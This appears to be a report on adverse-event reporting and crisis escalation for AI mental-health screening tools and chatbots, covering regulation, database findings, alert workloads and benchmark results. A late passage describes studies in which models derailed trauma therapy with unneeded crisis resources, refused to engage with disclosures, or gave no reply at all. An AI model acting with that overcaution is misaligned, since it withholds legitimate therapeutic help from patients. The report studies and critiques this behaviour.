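| US, 21 CFR 803 | Makers | The device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or had a malfunction likely to do so if repeated | 30 days, or 5 working days if the maker must act to prevent substantial harm to public health |
| US, 21 CFR 803 | Importers | The device may have contributed to a death or serious injury | 30 days |
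| US, 21 CFR 803 | Hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient clinics, but not doctors' offices | The device may have contributed to a death or serious injury | 10 working days |
| British device rules | Makers | An incident that directly or indirectly led, or might lead, to death, a serious deterioration in health or a serious public health threat | 15 days; 10 for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration; 2 for a public health threat |
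| EU Medical Device Regulation, Article 87 | Makers | Nearly the same as in Great Britain | The same as in Great Britain |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (for devices, from 2 August 2028) | Providers | For AI that is a medical device, only a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days; 2 for a widespread breach |

The rule in the last row prevents double reporting. Article 73 of the AI Act generally covers deaths and serious harm to health, but the maker of a medical device reports those under device law. The AI Act requires a separate report only for violations of fundamental rights. If a depression screening tool missed far more cases in one ethnic group, for example, the maker might have to report unlawful discrimination even if it knew of no injured patient. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the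 Act does not require authorities to pool or publish these reports.

The definitions of serious harm mostly describe physical injury. In the United States, an injury is serious if it threatens life, causes permanent damage or needs treatment to prevent such damage. British law also includes hospital stays and chronic disease. A suicide attempt will often qualify under both definitions. Six months of distress after a tool wrongly suggested psychosis might not qualify unless the person went into hospital or needed treatment to prevent more serious harm.

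### One missed case

Suppose a clinic uses a tool that rates patients as high or low risk for suicide, with a stated sensitivity of 80%. The tool rates a man as low risk, so his clinician cancels a follow-up call. A week later he attempts suicide and spends three days in hospital.

This is hard to call a malfunction, which US law defines as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. A tool with 80% sensitivity is expected to miss one case in five, so a single miss doesn't show that the tool malfunctioned. If the man had reported suicidal thoughts and a software fault had deleted his answer, that would be easier to call a malfunction.

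But even without a malfunction, a US maker must report if its device may have contributed to a serious injury. Poor design, inadequate labelling and user error all count as possible contributions. The clinician cancelled the call because of the low rating, so the maker should probably report. It is exempt only if a person qualified to make a medical judgement could reasonably conclude, from the information available, that the device played no part.

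British law is clearer. Its definition of an incident includes "an erroneous result provided by a diagnostic medical device" that informs a treatment decision. MHRA's guidance of the same name (2025) gives false negatives as an example. Neither document makes an exception for errors within the stated sensitivity, so the miss is an incident even if the maker expected it. It is also serious, because it may have led indirectly to a life-threatening injury. MHRA's *Vigilance reporting requirements* lists misdiagnosis and delayed diagnosis as indirect harms and tells makers to report if in doubt.

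In Britain, the deadline for reporting a serious deterioration depends on the maker's risk analysis. The MHRA considers the deterioration "unanticipated" if the analysis does not cover the situation that led to it. A maker that had listed a suicide attempt after a low rating as a risk would have 15 days to report the attempt, while one that had never considered that risk would have 10. If the man had died, both would have 10 days.

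A maker has more room in the EU to argue that an erroneous result is not reportable. The Medical Device Regulation's definition of an incident covers malfunctions, worsening performance, poor instructions and undesirable side effects, but does not mention erroneous results. The maker could say that the tool performed as its label promised. But a maker that is unsure whether a case is reportable must still report it.

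Small changes to the story can change the outcome:

| What happened | United States | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| A software fault deleted the man's answer about suicidal thoughts, and the clinician relied on the result | Report | Report |
| The tool worked as designed, and the clinician cancelled the call because of the result | Probably report | Report |
| The tool reported a "3% risk", and the clinician cancelled the call | Probably report | Unclear |
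| The clinician ignored the low rating and arranged a call, but the attempt came first | Probably no report | Probably no report |

In the third row, if 3 of every 100 people given a 3% risk attempt suicide, the estimate was accurate for the group, and the maker can argue that the result wasn't erroneous. Yet the clinician did the same thing and the patient came to the same harm. A company could therefore weaken its reporting duty by replacing a label with a percentage, although the percentage also gives the clinician more information.

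In Great Britain, an event can count as an adverse incident even if the user entered the wrong information. NHS's *Identifying adverse incidents for software as a medical device* includes the example of a user who enters the wrong value into a contraception app and becomes pregnant. The MHRA tells makers to consider whether the design or instructions made the error more likely. If a suicide screen misses a patient who hid suicidal thoughts, the maker may blame the patient's answers, but following the MHRA's advice could mean asking whether patients had to answer on a tablet in a crowded waiting room.

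### Who would know about it?

The legal answer matters only if someone connects the attempt to the low rating. The man may never have seen his result. Emergency department staff know about the attempt but probably not about the screen, which another service ran. The clinician, who does know about the screen, may not hear about the attempt for weeks. The maker knows what its software reported but has no routine way to learn what happened next.

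In the United States, the hospital that treated the man must report only if its staff have information that reasonably suggests the tool contributed. If the screening clinic is a doctor's office, it has no duty to report. The maker must report within 30 days of hearing about the case, but the rule doesn't require it to follow up everyone its tool rated as low risk.

British clinicians and patients can report incidents through the Yellow Card scheme. The MHRA passes these reports to the maker, which must decide whether the incident was serious. If the maker decides it was not, it must explain why, and the MHRA can overrule it. This is a useful check on a company that interprets the rules in its own favour, but it depends on someone outside the company reporting the incident first.

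### Why people don't report harm

The MHRA has tried to make the duty clearer for mental-health products. Its *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies (DMHTs)* (August 2025) explains new examples of serious incidents in the agency's guidance for software makers. These include an incorrect AI assessment that leads to misdiagnosis or unsuitable treatment, a therapy chatbot that encourages suicidal thoughts or delusions, and a fault in virtual reality therapy that makes symptoms worse. NICE, NHS clinicians, researchers and people with experience of mental illness advised on the changes.

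The first example confirms that a wrong screening result can be reportable. It gives no guidance on how makers should handle the errors they expect, and a tool with 80% sensitivity misses about one in five people who have the condition.

Clearer guidance for makers also can't help with harms that users never mention. In November 2025, the MHRA published research by the firm Woodnewton, which spoke to 131 adults, 39 teenagers and 30 professionals such as family doctors, therapists and social workers. Most of the adults had a diagnosed mental health condition. The researchers showed them examples of digital products and asked what they would do if one caused harm.

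Most users said they would not report a problem with a mental-health app. They would stop using the app and probably delete it. Some didn't know whom to tell or expected nothing to change, and one described complaining as "a hard thing to do if you were in a bad place". Users were more willing to speak up if a health professional had recommended the app, because they could tell that person.

People have to recognise harm before they can report it, and this was also an obstacle. Participants thought they would notice a medicine's side effects fairly easily, but mood changes for many reasons, and it is hard to judge your own. If an app didn't help, they tended to assume that it didn't suit them. Harm from a screening tool is even harder to recognise, because someone it wrongly reassures may feel better at first.

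None of the participants, including the professionals, named the Yellow Card scheme unprompted as the place to report such harm. Most liked it once they had seen it, but wanted a way to report inside the app. A report also brings no treatment, compensation or other individual redress to the person who makes it. These were group discussions and interviews, so they explain why people don't report harms but can't show what share go unreported.

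The MHRA has edited the Yellow Card website to make it clearer that people can report problems with digital mental-health products. It has also published online training with NHS England for the public and professionals, including teachers and nurses. The new wording will help people who reach the website but do little for those who have never heard of the scheme, so the training may matter more.

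### What FDA's database contains

FDA publishes the reports it receives in a database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked MAUDE to 823 AI devices with 510(k) clearance and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. The average of just over one report per device is misleading, because fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports. The two largest sources were a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone.

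| Type of report | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | 857 | 90.9% |
| Injury | 84 | 8.9% |
| Death | 2 | 0.2% |

In both death reports, the spouse of a glucose monitor user had told the company about the death, and nothing in either report suggested that the monitor was involved.

All 943 reports lacked the location of the event, 32% lacked its date and 30% lacked the reporter's occupation. For medical devices in general, the figures were 90%, 22% and 13%. Location matters particularly for AI, because a tool can work well in one clinic and badly in another. The researchers also state that 73% of the AI reports didn't record whether the reporter was a health professional, but their own counts come to 65%.

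One report describes a case much like the missed suicide risk. A patient had a normal result from HeartFlow, software that analyses blood flow to the heart, and later developed serious chest pain. A scan showed that the first result was a false negative. The company reported an injury, then traced the error to one of its analysts, not the software. It could do so because the scan gave a definite answer, whereas no scan can show what the man's suicide risk was a week before his attempt.

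Babic and colleagues argue that the reporting system suits faults in individual devices, whereas many AI errors are visible only across a group of patients. Poor calibration is one example. If a tool gives a healthy person an 80% chance of having a disease, nobody can tell from a report of that one case whether the estimate was wrong. Poor calibration also doesn't fit any of FDA's three categories (malfunction, injury and death).

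The number of reports is also a poor measure of safety. MAUDE doesn't record how many people used a device, and a company with many reports may be more diligent about reporting. A heart-monitoring platform had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send an emergency alert. Some failures are never reported because nobody thinks of them as incidents. For example, doctors may ignore a triage tool they find useless.

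The study left out devices that FDA had authorised only through the De Novo route, which a new kind of psychiatric screening tool would probably take. It therefore shows how the system handles AI in general but can't show how often psychiatric tools fail.

### Adverse events in trials

Trials should be better at reporting harm, because researchers know who is taking part and can ask them about it. A 2023 review by Gómez Bergin and colleagues, which the MHRA's August report cites, found that only 6 of 23 trials of digital mental-health interventions (26%) reported adverse events in their main results. *Patients prefer easy adverse event reporting* (Lukka, Vesterinen and colleagues, 2025) cites a larger review of mental-health app trials in which 55 of 171 (32%) did so.

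A trial may report no harm because its researchers did not look for any. Lukka and colleagues also describe a review of digital treatments for psychosis in which 16 of 34 datasets contained no adverse events, while the other 18 contained 593 among 1,600 participants. A gap that large suggests the researchers counted different things, though some treatments may also have been safer than others.

These were mostly trials of treatments. Researchers studying a screening tool would mainly need to look for harm to people after a wrong result, and would have to follow participants long enough to see it.

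Lukka and colleagues tested whether patients would report more if it took less effort. They studied 1,001 Finnish adults with depression in a trial of a therapeutic computer game. After each of the game's 28 levels, a box prompted patients to describe their experience, including any adverse events. Patients could also fill in a form from the main menu, send an email or telephone the trial staff.

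| Way of reporting | Patients who used it to report an adverse event |
|---|---|
| Prompt after each level | 113 (11.3%) |
| Email | 41 (4.1%) |
| Form in the menu | 11 (1.1%) |
| Telephone | 4 (0.4%) |

In all, 148 patients (14.8%) reported at least one event. The study did not assign patients to different reporting methods, so some who used the prompt might otherwise have sent an email. But the menu form was also inside the game, and only a tenth as many people used it as used the prompt, which suggests that asking patients matters more than having a form available.

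Everyone in the trial already had a professional treating them, and the researchers excluded people who were actively suicidal. Someone in crisis might ignore a prompt. A screening tool also doesn't have 28 levels to work through, and many patients use it only once. Its maker could send a short message a month later asking whether the person has since had a diagnosis, been in hospital or harmed themselves. The people worst off would be the least likely to answer, so the replies would underestimate serious harm.

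### Better categories for psychological harm

Taher, Bhanushali and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the gap from medical to psychological safety assessment*, asked 20 specialists in digital mental health how to adapt safety rules that regulators first developed for medicines. The panel answered three rounds of questions, and a proposal needed at least 80% support to count as agreed. All the experts in the final round wanted an increase in self-harm to count as a serious adverse event, and 94% wanted a suicide attempt to count, whether or not the person went to hospital. 89% wanted harm lasting more than six months to count too.

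These definitions would cover the man in the example even if he had treated himself at home, as well as prolonged distress after a false diagnosis. The panel thought that the Yellow Card category of "psychiatric disorders" could discourage people from reporting milder harm, and preferred "mental health adverse events" with subtypes.

Wider categories bring in more reports unrelated to the product, and someone has to read them. The panel saw this problem in therapy and agreed that short-term distress from discussing painful experiences was part of treatment and shouldn't count as an adverse event. A depression screen would need a similar exclusion, since questions about suicide can upset people without harming them. The study measured agreement among specialists, a quarter of whom worked in industry, and didn't test whether the new categories would identify more harm.

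### Near misses and expected errors

Suppose the tool rates a woman as low risk, but a nurse doubts the result, calls her and learns that she has a plan to end her life. Nobody is hurt. In Britain, the maker must report this because the rules cover incidents that might have led to serious harm, and the MHRA specifically includes harm that a health professional prevented. In the United States, the maker would have to report it only if the miss was a malfunction, and it is doubtful that an expected error counts as one. The FDA could close this gap by asking for reports of dangerous misses whether or not the device malfunctioned.

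Reporting every miss would create a lot of paperwork about tools that work as promised. If the suicide tool screened 50,000 patients a year and 500 of them attempted suicide within a month, a tool with 80% sensitivity would miss 100 of them. Investigating each of those cases separately would mostly confirm the tool's stated sensitivity.

Summary reports would take less work than individual ones. British rules already let a maker agree with the MHRA to report similar serious incidents together if it has identified their cause or already taken corrective action. A maker could use a summary report to list its expected misses and the number of people screened, and report unusual cases individually.

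British law also has a rule that would suit screening tools, but it applies only to laboratory tests and other in vitro diagnostics. Makers of these tests must tell the MHRA about any significant increase in expected erroneous results compared with the performance stated in the instructions. If the suicide tool were a blood test, this rule would clearly cover a rise from 100 misses to 200. For software that analyses answers or speech, only the general rule on trends applies, which leaves more to the maker's judgement. Extending the laboratory rule to all diagnostic software would reduce that discretion, although makers would still have to look for the cases their tools missed.

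Babic and colleagues would go further. They suggest that makers of AI devices tell FDA every three months about significant changes in training data or in how and where people use the device, and check whether similar patients get similar results. These reports and checks would catch problems that no patient can see, but they would heavily burden a small company whose tool has barely changed. The researchers also suggest labels like the model cards that ONC is now abolishing.

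### Public incident databases

The AI Incident Database and a similar monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, collect cases of AI failures mainly from news reports. Anyone can search them, and they include general-purpose chatbots that device rules don't cover. But because they rely on news coverage, they can pick up a death that leads to a lawsuit but will almost never include a depressed person whom a screening tool wrongly cleared.

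Incident counts can be misleading. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, among US users. They found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. An AI system estimated that these entries described 2 instances in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase in estimated instances came from two entries that described general patterns, one of them based on OpenAI's usage figures.

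The researchers then estimated the totals from other sources, chiefly OpenAI's data on how often its models responded badly:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| US conversations in which users sought support about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful or inadequate response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with such a response | 60% | 33% |

On these figures, chatbots became safer per conversation, but the total number of bad responses rose by about two-thirds. The estimates are rough because they assume that other companies' chatbots perform like OpenAI's. Allowing for uncertainty, the researchers estimated only a 59% chance that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen.

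The same problem would affect official reports about the suicide tool. Suppose one miss in 20 is reported to the maker. If the tool's sensitivity fell from 80% to 60%, its misses would double from 100 to 200 a year, and reports would rise from 5 to 10. A publicity campaign that doubled the reporting rate would produce the same rise in reports even if the tool hadn't changed. Chance could also produce it. If neither the tool nor the reporting rate changed and 15 reports arrived over two years, at least 10 would fall in the second year about 15% of the time.

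A calibration audit measures such a decline much better than incident reports do. Reports are more useful for finding failures that nobody thought to measure, such as a deleted answer or an alert that never arrived. A single detailed report may be enough to reveal one of these failures.

### The problem of proving cause

Regulators ask for reports before anyone has proved that the product caused the harm. A British manufacturer must report once a causal link is "reasonably possible", and can send the details later. Deciding whether to change or withdraw a product takes stronger evidence, which is hard to get in psychiatry because people become ill or get worse for many reasons at once.

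"AI psychosis" is the popular name for delusions that develop or worsen during heavy chatbot use. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) think that recognising this pattern could help regulators such as the MHRA begin to log AI-related harm, much as they log the side effects of medicines. But they warn that the name assumes a cause that nobody has established. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some of them would have been ill without the chatbot, but we can't tell how many from this figure. Au Yeung and colleagues therefore prefer the term "AI-associated psychosis", and a regulator could label its records in the same cautious way.

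A screening tool does harm when a wrong result keeps someone from getting help, so assessing that harm means asking what would have happened if the result had been right. A correct result might well have prevented the man's attempt if the clinic telephones every high-risk patient within two days, but it would probably have changed little if those patients wait six weeks for an appointment. A useful report would therefore include the software version, the exact result, what the clinician did because of it, and what the clinic normally does for patients rated as high risk. The clinic could supply most of this within the 10 or 15 days that British law allows, but the maker would have to ask for it.

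## What should happen when a tool detects or misses a crisis?

If a tool picks up signs that someone may be about to attempt suicide, it needs an escalation pathway, which is a set of steps for quickly alerting a person who can help. FDA's outside advisers wanted makers to plan for crises, and some US states require chatbot companies to have a crisis protocol. But Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* that no universally accepted standard exists for how a generative AI mental-health chatbot should respond. They found that guidance from the World Health Organization and the UK government agrees on a few basics: a chatbot should detect signs of crisis, match its response to the risk, and pass high-risk users to a person or an emergency service.

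### An escalation pathway, step by step

Imagine a chatbot that screens people for depression on behalf of a health service. A sound pathway could have eight steps, with someone responsible for each of them at any hour:

| Step | What happens | Who is responsible | At 3 a.m. on a Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection | A second model scores each message for signs of crisis | The maker | Runs as usual |
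| 2. Threshold | A score above a set level raises an alert | The maker proposes the level and the service's clinical lead approves it | The same level applies |
| 3. Message to the user | The chatbot gives crisis-line details and explains what will happen next | The maker, using wording that clinicians wrote | Lists only services that are open |
| 4. Human review | A reviewer reads the conversation and decides how urgent it is | The reviewer on duty | A night reviewer, or a crisis service under contract |
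| 5. Contact or handover | The reviewer phones the user or transfers them to a crisis team | The reviewer, until someone else accepts the case | A 24-hour crisis line replaces the user's own clinician |
| 6. Emergency action | The reviewer calls an ambulance if the user's life is in immediate danger | The reviewer, with advice from a senior clinician if time allows | A senior clinician is on call |
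| 7. Record | The software saves the score, version and times, and the reviewer adds the decision | The maker and the reviewer | The day team receives the record |
| 8. Later review | Clinicians check whether the user got help and whether any step failed | The clinical lead, with the maker | Starts on the next working day |

Responsibility for a crisis can easily lapse when a reviewer hands it over to someone else. If a reviewer emails a family doctor at 5 p.m. on Friday and the practice reopens at 9 a.m. on Monday, nobody may read the message for 64 hours. The reviewer should therefore stay responsible until another person confirms that they have taken over. Alerts can also wait before anyone reviews them. A service that reviews alerts only from nine to five on weekdays covers 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so if alerts arrived evenly, about three-quarters would have to wait.

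OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a simpler pathway, an optional feature that lets an adult name a friend, relative or carer as a contact. If automated monitoring detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then aim to review the situation in under an hour. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact gets a short message that asks them to check in with the user and includes none of the chat.

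This design gives users a choice and protects their privacy, but it depends on a contact who may be asleep or not know what to do. An hour may also be too long for someone about to act. OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* states that the feature is not an emergency service and warns users not to rely on it alone. Adults who haven't named a contact can still see helpline details, but the feature can't alert anyone for them.

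### One week of alerts

Suppose the screening service has 100,000 users a week, of whom 500 are in crisis, and its tool has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%.

1. The tool flags 450 of the 500 people in crisis and misses 50.
2. It also flags 2% of the other 99,500 users, or 1,990 people.
3. Reviewers therefore receive 2,440 alerts, of which 18% are true.
4. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes about 407 hours.

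An average of 14.5 alerts arrive every hour, and reviewing them takes 145 minutes of staff time. This is full-time work for about ten people, but the service would need more staff to cover nights and weekends. At least three reviewers must be on duty at all times, or 504 staffed hours a week, and they would still fall behind at busy times.

Human review makes the alerts much more reliable. If reviewers confirm 90% of the true alerts and wrongly confirm 5% of the false ones, they will contact 405 people in crisis and about 100 others. About 80% of the people they contact will be in crisis, compared with 18% of those the tool flagged. But the reviewers will also dismiss 45 people in crisis, almost as many as the tool missed.

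The largest chatbots could not easily review every case this way. More than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide, according to Cooper and colleagues. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 167,000 hours a week, the work of more than 4,000 full-time staff, even with no false alarms. Many of those users may not be in crisis, but a person or an automated system has to identify those who are.

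### What changing the threshold does

A lower threshold finds more people in crisis and creates more false alarms. The table shows plausible results for the same tool at four thresholds:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alerts a week | Share that are true | People missed | Review hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 96% | 95% | 5,455 | 9% | 20 | 909 |
| Original | 90% | 98% | 2,440 | 18% | 50 | 407 |
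| Higher | 84% | 99% | 1,415 | 30% | 80 | 236 |
| Highest | 78% | 99.5% | 888 | 44% | 110 | 148 |

Lowering the threshold from the original to the lowest setting would find 30 more people but add about 3,000 alerts. Reviewers would spend nearly 17 hours for each extra person found. That may be worthwhile if the service can hire more reviewers. If it can't, the queue will grow, and the 450 people the tool already flagged will wait longer for help.

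The service can avoid part of this trade-off by using two thresholds. Everyone above the lower one would see crisis-line details and a follow-up question about their safety, but only people above the original, higher one would go straight to a reviewer. Of the 50 people the tool used to miss, 30 would then get some help, and reviewers could see only those who gave a worrying answer to the follow-up question.

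### Do alerts lead to care?

The longest-running evidence comes from REACH VET, the US veterans' programme. It is slower than a crisis pathway, because it flags patients once a month, but it shows how many people a service can lose after a correct alert. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, counted how many flagged patients got through each stage:

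| Share of flagged patients | March 2017 | December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator acknowledged the flag | 87% | 98% |
| Clinician acknowledged it | 51% | 91% |
| Clinician re-evaluated the patient's care | 46% | 88% |
| Clinician tried to contact the patient | 43% | 86% |
| Clinician reached the patient | 32% | 61% |

The programme nearly doubled the share of patients it reached, mainly because more clinicians responded to the flags, but two in five flagged patients still never heard from anyone. In December 2018, 71% of attempts to contact a patient succeeded. At that rate, the screening service would speak to about 288 of its 500 users in crisis, although its tool had flagged 450. A maker that reports only its tool's sensitivity, which is 90% in this example, leaves out the flagged users whom nobody reaches.

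To estimate the programme's effects, McCarthy and colleagues compared patients' records for the six months before and after a flag. They compared these changes with those among patients just below the cut-off, and with changes in the same two risk groups before the programme began. The study covered 173,313 people. The programme was associated with about 8 fewer psychiatric admissions per 100 patients and an increase of about 8 percentage points in the share of patients with a new safety plan.

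The 5-percentage-point reduction in documented suicide attempts is less certain, because it was only 2 points before the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The groups' attempt rates were also following slightly different trends before the flags, which weakens the comparison.

The evidence on deaths is weaker still. Dent and colleagues estimated that the programme's patients had 8% fewer suicides over two years, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 32% fewer to 24% more. They calculated that detecting a 10% difference over one year would take about 1.4 million patients. The programme may therefore save some lives even if no feasible study could show it.

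How an alert appears on the screen also matters. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where not all sites screened every patient for suicide risk. A model used health records to estimate each patient's risk of a suicide attempt in the next 30 days. If the risk was 2% or more, the software randomly showed the clinician either a pop-up or a passive note in the patient's summary panel. It showed one of these alerts at 596 of 7,732 appointments.

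| | Pop-up | Passive note |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician chose to assess suicide risk | 42% | 4% |
| Clinician documented an assessment | 22% | 4% |

A year earlier, without any alerts, clinicians in the same clinics had documented an assessment for 8% of comparable appointments. The passive note therefore seems to have had no effect. The pop-up worked much better, but clinicians still did not act on more than half of the pop-ups, and when they chose to assess the patient, they left no record of it about half the time.

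The trial can't show whether pop-ups prevent suicide attempts, because neither group had a documented attempt, or even documented suicidal thoughts, in the 30 days after an appointment. The model gave the 561 patients an average risk of just over 3%, which implies about 19 attempts. The hospital may not have known about attempts treated at other hospitals, but the absence of any documented attempts suggests that the model's estimates were too high for these clinics. Estimates that are too high can trigger unnecessary pop-ups, which make clinicians more likely to ignore later ones.

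### Lessons from 350,000 coaching conversations

*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how Grow Therapy, a US company, handles safety concerns that arise when patients use its AI coach between therapy sessions. Over ten months, the coach held 352,649 conversations. A separate language model checked every patient message. If it detected a lower-level concern, the coach asked about the patient's safety and offered resources. If it detected something more serious, such as active suicidal thoughts, the software paused the conversation, displayed the 988 crisis line number and notified the patient's therapist, who decided when to restore access.

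The company's software scores every conversation, and clinicians review a selection that favours safety alerts, low scores and unusually long chats. They also review a random sample of unflagged conversations. Clinicians confirmed quality problems about four times as often in flagged conversations as in unflagged ones. The company chose not to have clinicians check every reply. Scult and colleagues cite research showing that even motivated people struggle to watch for rare events for more than half an hour.

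These reviews showed that the software was sending people with panic symptoms to crisis resources unnecessarily. The company adjusted the thresholds, and Scult and colleagues report that false alarms fell without the tool becoming worse at detecting serious concerns. They give no figures for either result and don't report how many crises the tool missed or how quickly therapists responded. Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, and the other two advise or collaborate with it. The study shows that a company can run such a pathway at scale, but it doesn't show how many people the pathway helps.

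Grow Therapy also has an advantage over a public screening app because every user already has a therapist. But it is still unclear who would see an alert in the therapist's online portal at 3 a.m.

### How well do chatbots respond to suicidal users?

Recent language models handle obvious crises much better than older ones. In August 2026, Transluce, a research organisation that evaluates AI, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model variants. The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they were more likely to help users connect with other people. They did worse when signs of a crisis appeared in a practical task, such as a request for a story that seemed to be about the user's own suicide. A screening tool particularly needs to recognise these indirect signs, because people can understand a plain statement without software.

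Test scores depend heavily on what the test counts. In *K-Bench* (2026), which used 200 simulated conversations, the leading models scored above 95 for handling risk, although weaker ones varied widely in how well they explored it. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test, in which clinicians wrote 718 conversations and approved a checklist for each. The median model of the 25 tested met 71% of the criteria, weighted by importance, and the best met 88%.

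In 35% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it still left out a specified step, such as naming the right crisis service. But when Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these failures, they found that the model had still offered some route to human help in 94.5% of them. More alarmingly, one model returned no reply at all in 34% of conversations where the user's distress was escalating, compared with 0.8% of those about suicide planning. A test that rewarded refusals would have scored each missing reply as a success.

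A chatbot's results also may not carry over to other products that use the same model. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 30 suicide-related questions to five models, 100 times each, through both the consumer chatbot and the developer interface. The models directly answered the riskiest questions 4.6% of the time in the consumer versions and 24.8% of the time through the developer interface. Transluce found that consumer apps were not generally safer, apart from their crisis-resource banners. The difference may be because Transluce tested long conversations, while Cantor and colleagues tested single questions. Either way, a company that builds a screening tool on one of these models has to add its own safeguards and test the finished product.

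Products designed for mental health are not reliably safer. Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of mental-health chatbots and found that most crisis protocols were underdeveloped and few studies had people monitoring conversations. HopeBot, which asks the PHQ-9 depression questions, responded to simulated suicidal messages with generic reassurance and did not direct the user to emergency care. Five of the studies excluded people with suicidal thoughts. This protected the participants but left little evidence about the users who most need a working crisis protocol.

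A chatbot that recognises a crisis can still give useless information about where to get help. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a 2026 review, describes a test of 29 chatbots in which most offered emergency resources but often got the details wrong. Makers should therefore check every phone number their tool displays, in every country where they sell it.

### Too much escalation or too little?

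A user can die if a tool misses a crisis. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who told a chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, parents or best friend, and who later died. A single case can't show that an alert would have saved her, but only the chatbot could have raised one. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment*, a review of 11 studies, cites a test in which 48% of commercial chatbot apps failed to direct suicidal users to emergency services.

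Unnecessary escalation also does harm. A false alarm may bring police to someone's door or end a conversation that was helping. Companies publish little about how often this happens. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) gives one company's total number of referrals, but it does so in the context of violence and without a baseline, so the figure can't be used to estimate how often police visit people at risk of suicide.

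Too much caution can also interfere with treatment. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 250 scenarios from prolonged exposure, a therapy in which people with post-traumatic stress disorder deliberately recount what happened to them. The models interrupted the exercise with calming techniques, false reassurance and crisis resources. In the most severe scenarios, three of the four scored between 0.22 and 0.33 out of 1 for therapeutic appropriateness, despite acknowledging the patient's feelings almost perfectly.

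The study used language models for scoring and included no patients, so it shows departures from a treatment protocol, not actual harm. There is also good reason for a chatbot to be more careful with someone who is alone at night than a therapist would be in the same room. But the problem is relevant to screening, because a tool that abandons its questions as soon as a user mentions self-harm won't establish whether the user has a plan.

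A tool can be cautious in a crisis and still engage with the person. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on disclosures of suicidal thoughts and self-harm. The risky replies mostly ignored the disclosure or refused to engage with it. When the researchers gave the models a response protocol that clinicians had developed, the replies became less risky and the models refused less often.

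Concealment is the hardest harm to measure. At the lowest threshold in the table, the screening tool flags 480 people in crisis instead of 450. Suppose the service sends police after every alert, users find out, and some of those in crisis start hiding it so well that the tool can't detect them. If just over 6% did so, the tool would flag fewer than 450, and the lower threshold would have made detection worse. Nobody knows the true percentage, and the VA, Vanderbilt and Grow Therapy studies didn't measure it.

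More forceful action should require more certainty. A question about safety takes a user only a few seconds to answer, so the tool can ask it even when the risk is low. A person should review the case before anyone phones the user. An ambulance or the police should be sent against a user's wishes only if a reviewer has good reason to think that the user's life is in immediate danger and that no gentler step would work in time.

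### What "human oversight" must specify

Many makers say their product has human oversight or a "human in the loop". Birk and colleagues argue that this isn't a safety claim unless the maker names the people responsible and explains what information reaches them, when they step in and whether they can change someone's care. They also ask what training these people have had.

Without those details, a claim of "human review" can be true but uninformative. If the screening service employed one full-time reviewer, that person could read about 240 of the week's 2,440 alerts, and the maker could still advertise human review. Reviewers' authority matters as much as their number. In OpenAI's feature, reviewers decide whether to notify the trusted contact, but the published steps don't include phoning the user.

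A useful statement for the screening service might read:

A trained crisis worker reviews every alert within 15 minutes, at any hour. They see the whole conversation, any earlier alerts and the user's phone number, if the user has given one. They can phone the user, transfer them to a crisis line or call an ambulance without the maker's permission. A senior clinician is always on call. If the wait exceeds 15 minutes, the service brings in more reviewers.

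A buyer can check each of these promises, for example by asking for the waiting times on Saturday nights. The service should also test its reviewers, who may get used to dismissing alerts because more than four in five are false. It could add realistic mock cases to the queue, with the reviewers' prior agreement, and count how many they catch.

In a trial of the therapy chatbot Therabot, clinicians supervised every reply and stepped in 13 times to correct problems such as inappropriate medical advice, according to Olisaeloka and colleagues. This level of supervision is reasonable for a trial but would be impractical for a service with 100,000 users a week. The trial also tested the safety of the chatbot and its supervisors together, so a company that later sells the chatbot without the supervisors needs new evidence of safety.

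### Learning from a missed crisis

A service has to find missed crises before it can learn from them. Of the 97,560 users the tool leaves unflagged, only 50 are in crisis. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged conversations would probably include at most one of them, and often none. The 3,015 users who scored between the original threshold and the lowest one include 30 of those 50 people, so a sample of 500 from that group would include about five.

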